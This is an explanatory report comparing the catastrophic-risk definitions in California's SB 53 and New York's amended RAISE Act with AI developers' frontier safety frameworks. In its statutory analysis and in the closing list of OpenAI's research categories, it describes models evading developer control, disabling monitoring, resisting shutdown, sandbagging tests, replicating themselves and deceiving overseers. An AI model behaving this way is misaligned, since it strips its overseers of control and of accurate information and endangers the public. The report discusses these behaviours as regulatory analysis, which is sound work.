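# How SB 53 and the RAISE Act Define Catastrophic Risk, Compared With AI Developers' Own Risk Categories

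## The two laws and the duties that depend on the definition

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulate the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require these companies to publish how they manage the most serious dangers of their models and to report certain incidents to the state. Most of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which broadly means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

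AI companies were writing about such dangers before either state passed its law, but they used different terms. Their safety frameworks mostly sort risk by domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set limits based on what a model can do. Checking whether a company has complied with the law therefore requires matching the company's categories to the law's definition.

### Which models and which companies

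Both laws start from the "foundation model", an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can do a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" once its training has taken more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations. The total includes further training of an existing model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that a model can therefore pass this threshold after its first training run has ended.

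A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer and has some of the duties, but not the heaviest. A bank with $40 billion in revenue that buys access to another company's model has none of them. The National Law Review (2026) guide to the New York law likewise notes that buying an AI application does not turn a business into a developer.

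It is harder to tell whether a firm is covered if it takes another company's frontier model and trains it further. Cooley advises such firms to check whether the New York law applies to them. The wording suggests that light fine-tuning alone probably doesn't bring a firm under the law, because a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and light fine-tuning uses far less than 10^26 operations.

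The two laws differ slightly in coverage. The RAISE Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. SB 53 has neither clause. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it need not review the definition of catastrophic risk.

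### From a veto to chapter 96

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In these voluntary documents, each company named dangers it would test for and described the safeguards it would add if a model reached a given level of ability. Each company could revise its document at any time. Both legislatures built on this practice. SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policy documents, state that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". They add that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence in the amended RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill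 S8828.

California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A working group of experts then wrote recommendations for him, and the legislature cited them in SB 53, a narrower bill based on disclosure requirements. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

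New York, by contrast, started with the stricter approach and later moved away from it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. The signed text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the term "critical harm" and set its threshold at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. It covered companies based on their computing spending (over $100 million in total on training frontier models) rather than their revenue. It also prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

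Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The rewrite, S8828, cleared both houses by 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to the bill history in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It repealed the December text and replaced it with a law that copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, drops the prohibition on deployment, and moves the start date to 1 January 2027.

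Some accounts of the December law include provisions that were not in it. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsor's announcement on the day of signing, mentions fines of $3 million for repeat violations and a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Both come from amendments the sponsors had agreed with Hochul, not from the text she signed that day. Cooley describes the original Act as having a yearly independent audit and a section protecting employees who report dangers. Neither is in S6953-B, the version that became law, so they probably come from an earlier draft.

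In both states, the definition now determines what a company must assess, publish and report, and what it must not make misleading statements about. It no longer determines whether a company may release a model, because the deployment ban was removed.

### Who must do what, and by when

Filings go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and, in New York, to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the Department of Financial Services. The table lists the duties under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

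| Duty | Who must act | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report: basic facts about the model | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
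| Transparency report: summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Same as above | The public |
| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES; DIGIT |
| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times | Covers any statement |
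| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours | Cal OES; DIGIT |
| Disclosure of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours | Police or another appropriate authority |

The **framework** matters most, because a large frontier developer must comply with it as well as publish it. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to judge dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models internally. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" these subjects, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them, which may make New York's requirement slightly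 easier to enforce.

Only part of the **transparency report** depends on the definition. Every frontier developer must publish basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card or model card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model, satisfies the duty if it contains the required information. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the published version if they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

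The **summaries on internal use** cover a danger the public cannot observe, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. In California, a developer can set its own reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. In New York, DIGIT must agree to any departure from the quarterly schedule, and its current guidance, as the National Law Review describes it, sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests.

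Under the **ban on false statements**, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The deadlines for **incident reports** differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that it has, so a company cannot wait for its investigation to finish. DIGIT treats the 24-hour warning as an addition to the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*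 (2026). Two of the four kinds of reportable incident refer to catastrophic risk by name, so a company must apply the definition to tell whether it has to report them.

SB 53 also uses the term in its whistleblower rules. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing safety risks who disclose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and a large frontier developer must give them a way to report such dangers anonymously within the company. The amended RAISE Act has no such rules. It instead requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their significant owners and contact persons, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of DIGIT's running costs.

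### Penalties

In California, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original Act. The grounds are the same in both states: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. New York adds $1,000 a day for not filing the disclosure statement or for leaving false information in it uncorrected.

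Both main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. The $80 million start-up in the earlier example must also report critical safety incidents, but neither clause provides a fine if it does not. For a company over the $500 million revenue line, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so any deterrent effect probably comes more from the prospect of a public lawsuit over a broken safety commitment than from the fine.

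### Late 2026: preparations in New York and a contest in Washington

In autumn 2026, New York prepared to enforce the RAISE Act without changing its definition of catastrophic risk. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers (2026), which also notes that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Hochul had said New York could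 go on to require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That would probably need new legislation, because the amended Act lets DIGIT consider extra reporting and publication requirements, and a kill switch is neither.

The larger uncertainty is federal pre-emption, the power of Congress to displace state law. SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, and so far no federal law has. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July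 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted. None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the bill that bears most directly on the two laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June 2026 draft proposed pre-empting state laws for three years. The version they introduced on 23 July uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although the word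 "new" makes it arguable whether the bar would apply to laws already enacted.

Then the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns the clause into a floor, so state rules more protective than the federal ones would survive. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Trahan has not published the full text, and someone would still have to decide whether, for example, a 72-hour deadline with a $3 million ceiling is "more protective" than whatever Congress enacts. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a 1 December panel at which the head of a technology trade association still wanted one harmonised national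 standard, while a Utah legislator objected that three years of pre-emption "is a lifetime in AI". Until Congress or a court acts, companies have to comply with the state laws as written.

### Harm thresholds and capability thresholds

A harm threshold is defined by an amount of damage, such as 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a capability threshold by what a model can do. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest model could "help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat" and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. The New York State Senate quoted this passage on a page supporting the RAISE Act. OpenAI's finding describes a capability and includes no casualty figure. Testers can reach such a finding before the model goes on sale and without anyone falling ill.

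To determine whether that finding amounts to a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, an assessor also has to estimate how likely a novice is to try, how likely the model's help is to turn failure into success, and whether the resulting outbreak would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The legal conclusion can therefore differ from the capability result. A model might be good at explaining how to reproduce a pathogen too weak to hurt more than a handful of people. Another might cross no biological or cyber threshold but still, if left unsupervised with access to payment systems, take more than $1 billion by fraud.

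In both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the definition of catastrophic risk sets a harm threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The framework clause requires a large frontier developer to set thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Both laws leave the developer to choose these capability thresholds and to work out how they relate to the harm threshold.

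## Applying the statutory definition step by step

The definition of catastrophic risk that SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share is one long sentence followed by a list of exclusions. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the California text, and the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the near-identical New York version. An assessor can break the definition into seven questions:

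1. Is there a foreseeable and material risk?
2. Does it come from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model?
3. Would that activity materially contribute to the harm?
4. Would the harm be death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or property damage or loss of more than $1 billion?
5. Would all of that harm arise from a single incident?
6. In that incident, would a frontier model be doing at least one of these things: giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user?
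7. Does the risk fall outside the exclusions?

A risk is catastrophic in the legal sense only if all seven answers are yes. The laws don't prescribe an order, so an assessor may save time by starting with question 6, which rules out most ordinary accidents.

Both legislatures defined "property", "deploy" and "frontier model", but not "foreseeable", "material", "materially contribute", "serious injury", "single incident", "expert-level", "meaningful", "cyberattack" or "evading". SB 53 must be construed liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which favours the broader reading of an unclear word. The amended RAISE Act has no such requirement, so a New York court could read the same word more narrowly.

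### The risk and the developer's part in it

The numbers in the definition apply to the harm that could follow, which may differ from the actual harm. Suppose a man releases a nerve agent that he made with a model's help, and a change of wind keeps the death toll at three. The risk may still have been catastrophic if a release in ordinary weather would have killed hundreds. Conversely, 60 deaths from a chain of events that nobody could have anticipated don't by themselves prove that the risk was foreseeable. Neither law specifies whose foresight counts. A court would probably ask what a competent developer could have anticipated, and the company's own test results would be important evidence.

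The definition uses materiality twice. A "material risk" is one large enough to matter, although neither law attaches a probability to it. "Materially contribute" concerns how much the developer's activity would add to the harm. A risk can pass one test and fail the other. For example, an attack may be quite likely while the model's part in it is trivial.

The four activities cover a model's whole life. "Development" includes the period before release, and "use" includes work by the developer's own staff. "Storage" matters because thieves could copy a model's weights from a badly protected server. "Deployment" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A risk that arises while outside testers have the model would therefore have to fall under one of the other three activities, most likely development.

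A risk can meet the definition even if a person directly causes the deaths. If a terrorist group kills 200 people with a weapon that a model helped it build, the group is to blame, but the developer's release of the model may still have contributed materially to the deaths. The amended RAISE Act lets a large frontier developer argue in a lawsuit that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, but this does not change the definition.

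### Counting people and dollars

The casualty threshold is more than 50 people, so an attack that would kill or seriously injure exactly 50 falls short. The clause most naturally describes one group of people, each of whom dies or is seriously injured, so deaths and serious injuries count together. An attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 others has 55 victims and meets the threshold. A less natural reading would require more than 50 deaths or more than 50 serious injuries.

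Casualties and property damage can't be added together to meet the definition. An attack that kills 40 people and causes $900 million in damage falls short of both thresholds, while one that hurts nobody and destroys $1.1 billion of equipment meets the damage threshold. This holds even though many people would consider the first attack worse. Damage must exceed $1 billion, so exactly $1 billion doesn't qualify.

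What counts as a "serious injury" is uncertain. Both laws use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere, but their definitions of catastrophic risk use only "serious injury". A court could infer that severe psychological harm also counts, or it could attribute the difference to careless drafting. This rarely matters for a risk assessment, since an attack that could seriously injure 45 people could usually injure 55. It matters much more when someone has to classify an event that has already happened.

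"Property" means tangible or intangible property, which would ordinarily include buildings, money in bank accounts, data and trade secrets. A separate section of each law excludes losses in the value of equity. If a cyberattack on a listed company causes a $2 billion fall in its share value and destroys data worth $300 million, the assessor counts only the $300 million, which is below the damage threshold. If the destroyed data were worth $1.1 billion, that loss alone would meet the threshold.

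The equity rule covers a fall in value, so the theft of $1.2 billion worth of shares probably still counts as a loss of property. The rule does not mention bonds or cryptocurrency, so it is unclear whether a fall in their value counts. The laws also do not specify whether a factory's lost income during a shutdown is "damage to, or loss of, property", or how to value wiped records that have no market price. An assessor whose total reaches $1.3 billion only by including lost income should therefore also show the total without it. The text does not exclude the developer's own property, so a model that escaped control and destroyed more than $1 billion worth of its developer's data could meet the threshold.

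### What counts as one incident

If ten losses of $200 million each are parts of one incident, the risk is catastrophic in the legal sense because they total $2 billion, but if they are ten incidents, it is not, because no single loss exceeds $1 billion.

Some cases are fairly clear. If a model releases malicious software that drains ten banks overnight, that looks like one incident with ten victims. Ten frauds by ten unconnected users over a year look like ten incidents, even if the same model carried out all of them. A single release of a pathogen is probably one incident even if the deaths continue for months, because the harm only has to "arise from" the incident.

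The difficult case falls between these. Suppose one copy of a model uses the same stolen credentials to rob a different bank every two days for three weeks. The developer could point out that the California legislature deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier draft, which suggests that lawmakers did not want to count a campaign as one incident. The Attorney General could answer that one intrusion with many consequences is still a single incident, and that SB 53 calls for a liberal reading. The developer's argument seems the stronger one when the robberies are separate decisions, but it is weaker when a single compromise made them all possible.

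### The three kinds of conduct

A disaster of any size falls outside the definition unless a frontier model does one of the listed things. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists use a model to calculate doses, and an error by the model kills 60 patients. The model has not helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or escaped anyone's control, and an honest error under supervision is not one of the four listed crimes. The deaths would therefore fall outside the definition, even if they all arose from one incident.

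The definition covers weapons assistance whether or not a human directs the model. The help must be "expert-level", which neither law defines. It could mean help as good as a specialist would give, or help that lets a novice do what normally takes a specialist. Under either reading, a model that corrects a failed laboratory procedure is more likely to qualify than one that repeats textbook material.

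For cyberattacks and the four listed crimes, the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition doesn't specify whose oversight. If a criminal reviews every command a model proposes during an attack on a power grid, the attack has human supervision and seems to fall outside this part of the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. If the criminal names a target and leaves the model to work alone overnight, the attack probably qualifies. If the criminal approves each target but never looks at the method, the result depends on what "meaningful" requires.

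Murder and theft depend partly on the offender's state of mind. The test is whether the conduct would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human", but the definition does not specify how to attribute an intention to a model. The short list of crimes also omits arson, so an unsupervised model that burned down a $2 billion warehouse would qualify only if its conduct were also a cyberattack or an escape from control.

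The evading-control part of the definition doesn't require a crime. A model that disables its monitoring, keeps running after its developer tries to stop it and causes a fatal accident could qualify even if its conduct would not be murder. Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights also removes the model from the developer's control, but the thief, rather than the model, does the evading, so this part of the definition probably doesn't apply to the theft itself.

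The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, explains the choice of these three kinds of conduct. It starts from the advice of Governor Newsom's expert working group that lawmakers concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older tools such as search engines. The committee's staff reasoned that each kind of conduct would previously have required expert knowledge. They wrote that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can guide that person through making a new one.

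This explanation fits weapons assistance best. It fits unsupervised crime less well, since human gangs already commit ransomware attacks and fraud on a large scale. Apart from the exclusion for public information, the final text has no general requirement that a model make things worse than existing tools would, so an assessor has to consider that comparison under "materially contribute".

### What the exclusions remove

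The exclusion for **publicly accessible information** covers information that a model outputs if it is available in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A rival chatbot's answer therefore doesn't count as a public source. The exclusion applies only to information, so it doesn't cover an attack that a model carries out, even if the technique is publicly known.

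The exclusion's limits will probably matter most for biological weapons. The committee's September analysis cites a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without specialised training questioned several chatbots. Within an hour they had identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained detailed protocols and the names of DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. Much of that material may have been available in separate publications, so a developer could argue that the exclusion covers it. A regulator could answer that scattered papers are not "substantially similar" to an assembled plan with advice on each step. The committee's comparison with search engines supports the regulator's reading.

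The exclusion for **lawful activity of the federal government** would cover, for example, a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model. It does not mention state or foreign governments, and unlawful federal activity still falls within the definition. It is unclear whether a private contractor's work counts as the government's activity. Separately, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

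The exclusion for **harm in combination with other software** applies if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because question 3 already requires a material contribution. It may mainly reassure developers whose models are minor parts of larger systems. For example, if a model only formats a trading program's daily reports, a theft carried out through that program is not a catastrophic risk from the model.

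### How the wording changed

The shared definition went through several drafts. SB 53 originally had a higher casualty threshold and a broader list of conduct, and the original RAISE Act's "critical harm" had a different structure. The table compares the final text with SB 53 as it stood on 8 July 2025 and with the original RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate printed as S6953-B. The July version of SB 53 is taken from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month.

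| Element | SB 53 draft, 8 July 2025 | Original RAISE Act: critical harm | SB 53 as signed and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion, to rights in money or property | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, in damage to or loss of property |
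| Events counted together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | No rule | A single incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with creation or release | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release |
| Cyberattack | Conducting or assisting one | Covered if it is a qualifying crime | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Any penal-law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, without meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
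| Evading control | Included | Not a separate category | Included |
| Exclusions | None in the definition | None in the definition | Public information, lawful federal activity, non-material contribution; loss of equity value does not count as damage |

Lowering the casualty threshold brought in events with 51 to 100 victims. The case of 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries meets the final threshold but would not have met the one in the July draft or the original RAISE Act. An event with exactly 100 victims would have met the original RAISE Act's threshold but not the July draft's. New York's change from "at least" to "more than" $1 billion excluded only losses of exactly $1 billion.

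The committee never explained why it chose 50. The July analysis describes the 100-person threshold as "high" and suited to "only the most dire situations", but the amended bill text later in the same document replaces 100 with 50. The committee discussed its reasons for other amendments, including a revenue threshold and 24-hour reporting of imminent dangers. It listed the new number under "clarifying, technical, and cleanup" changes, although halving the number of victims required is more than a technical change. Neither committee analysis connects the figure to an estimate of what models could do, which gives readers no reason to treat 50 as a scientific finding. The findings in New York's amended Act don't explain the figure either.

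The other changes to SB 53 mostly narrowed it, and the record gives clearer reasons for them. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that "scheme, or course of conduct" contradicted "single incident" and greatly expanded the bill. It also objected that the draft covered a model that merely "assists" in a cyberattack, which existing software can do. The September analysis says the bill was later narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The final text drops schemes and courses of conduct, so ten linked $200 million frauds that would have counted together under the July draft now count only if they form one incident. It also drops assistance with cyberattacks, so an attack that humans direct with a model's help no longer qualifies.

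The coalition had asked lawmakers to leave out blackmail, theft by deception, cyber threats, publicly available data, non-material contributions and, it seems, federal operations. Lawmakers excluded the last three but kept extortion, theft by false pretense and unsupervised cyberattacks. They also kept evasion of human control, which the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, had criticized as a "highly abstract" risk with no clear technical criteria. That criticism still has some force, since the final text doesn't explain what counts as evasion.

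When New York replaced critical harm with catastrophic risk, it changed which conduct the Act covers as well as the numbers. The original Act covered almost any serious crime that a model committed by itself, including reckless and grossly negligent ones, so the warehouse fire in the earlier example could have qualified. It could also have covered a fatal error by an unsupervised model, if a person who made the same error would have been guilty of a crime. The amended Act excludes such cases unless the model was evading control, and it covers help with weapons only if that help is expert-level.

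The original RAISE Act made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what other people did with its model. If a human inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it, and the person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities. The harm also had to be one that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced. The amended definition replaces these conditions with the single requirement of material contribution. A terrorist attack that no reasonable safeguard could have prevented or reduced might now be a catastrophic risk, although it would not have been a critical harm.

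### Errors in published summaries

None of the three kinds of conduct meets the definition by itself, although they often appear as a bulleted list, which can make them look like separate triggers. If a model escapes its test environment for an hour and harms nobody, the escape might be evidence of a catastrophic risk, but an assessor would still have to show that a similar escape could foreseeably cause harm above the threshold in a single incident.

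Another error is to treat 50 victims as enough. "Fifty people" is a convenient label for the threshold, but the text requires at least 51. The opposite mistake is to count only deaths. The September analysis summarises catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", and the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis prepared for the floor vote, repeats the phrase. Both leave out serious injuries, so a reader who relied on them would wrongly exclude a chemical release that blinded 200 people and killed nobody. The September analysis makes this mistake only in its summary and gives the full definition later.

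Summaries that still give New York's threshold as 100 people describe the December text. That text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, about a week before Hochul signed the replacement, so it was in force for a few days at most. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* wrongly puts the threshold at 100 million people, perhaps by confusing it with the original Act's $100 million test for computing costs.

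### Who can change the definition

In California, only the legislature can change the definition of "catastrophic risk". The Department of Technology's annual review doesn't cover it, and the department's recommendations don't bind lawmakers. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but not "catastrophic risk". The business coalition objected to that power, and the September amendments replaced it with the department's advisory role. Cal OES can issue rules that accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of California's, but those rules would not change the definition.

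California lawmakers would also have to make any change twice, because SB 53 repeats the definition in the Labor Code for its whistleblower rules. That copy uses "foundation model" where the main definition uses "frontier model", so it can cover danger from a frontier developer's smaller models. If the legislature changed the casualty figure in only one place, employees and compliance teams would have different thresholds.

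New York gives its regulator more discretion. From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report that includes any recommended updates to the Act, and it could recommend a new definition of catastrophic risk. It may also adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". That power probably covers a rule that explains "serious injury" or lists the factors that make several losses a single incident. A rule that lowered the threshold from 50 people to 25 would contradict the statute, so the legislature would have to make that change.

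The two definitions could therefore diverge even if neither legislature acts. New York's Act does not cross-reference California's, so a California amendment would have no effect in New York. A DIGIT rule on the meaning of "single incident" would not bind a California court, although lawyers there might cite it.

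## How developers define their risk categories and thresholds

Because both laws let each large frontier developer choose its own capability thresholds, an assessor has to start from each company's own documents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with published frameworks in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ considerably in their details, and OpenAI uses different sizes of harm in two of its documents.

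### Versions in force

METR's list mostly covers texts from 2025, and four of these five companies have since replaced theirs. It lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The version history in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists versions 2.0 and 3.0 in 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

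In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), dated 8 April, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. xAI called its document a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 and has called it a Frontier AI Framework since December 2025. The current edition, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the exception. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appeared to be the latest published text at the beginning of December 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. The article also reports the company as saying that most of the framework dates to December 2023. That understates the April 2025 revision, which changed the list of categories and dropped the "low" and "medium" levels.

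A threshold quoted without its version number can therefore mislead. A document published in January 2026 may cite an Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI threshold that the company has since reworded or removed.

### How a risk becomes a category

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses its categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains five tests, and OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes all of them:

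1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the path leads to harm of the size that OpenAI calls severe.
4. Net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using tools from around 2021 and no frontier AI.
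5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework for some of the criteria it uses to choose risk categories. Meta used four tests (plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable), and OpenAI added the requirement that a risk be measurable.

That addition can keep a danger off the main list for reasons unrelated to its size. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological risks alongside biological and chemical ones. It then moved the nuclear and radiological risks to a lower status, because much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified and OpenAI can't fully study these risks outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

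OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision because it concluded that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. It now handles persuasion through usage policies and investigations of influence operations. Five months later, by contrast, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported.

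The two companies may largely agree about how persuasive models are. A covert campaign to sway an election usually works gradually, and people can sometimes expose and counter it, so it would be unlikely to pass OpenAI's fifth test however effective it was. A company without that test can more easily include such campaigns in its risk categories.

OpenAI's "net new" test compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the bar does not rise each time another chatbot comes out. If a 2025 model could help a novice with a dangerous procedure and a 2026 model can do the same, the second model's help still counts as new. If the baseline were whatever was already on the market, developers could use each release to justify the next. The drawback is that the test can overstate how much a particular model adds to the danger, which OpenAI addresses in a separate clause on competitors.

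### Categories that trigger safeguards and categories under study

A risk that passes all five of OpenAI's tests becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It measures capabilities in each category for every covered deployment and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold.

Dangers that fail at least one test but could still contribute to severe harm become Research Categories, for which OpenAI develops threat models and better tests. There are five:

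- Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests from how the model performs in real use, so that the results mislead.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources.
- Undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving human overseers or planting flaws in safety code.
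- Nuclear and radiological capabilities.

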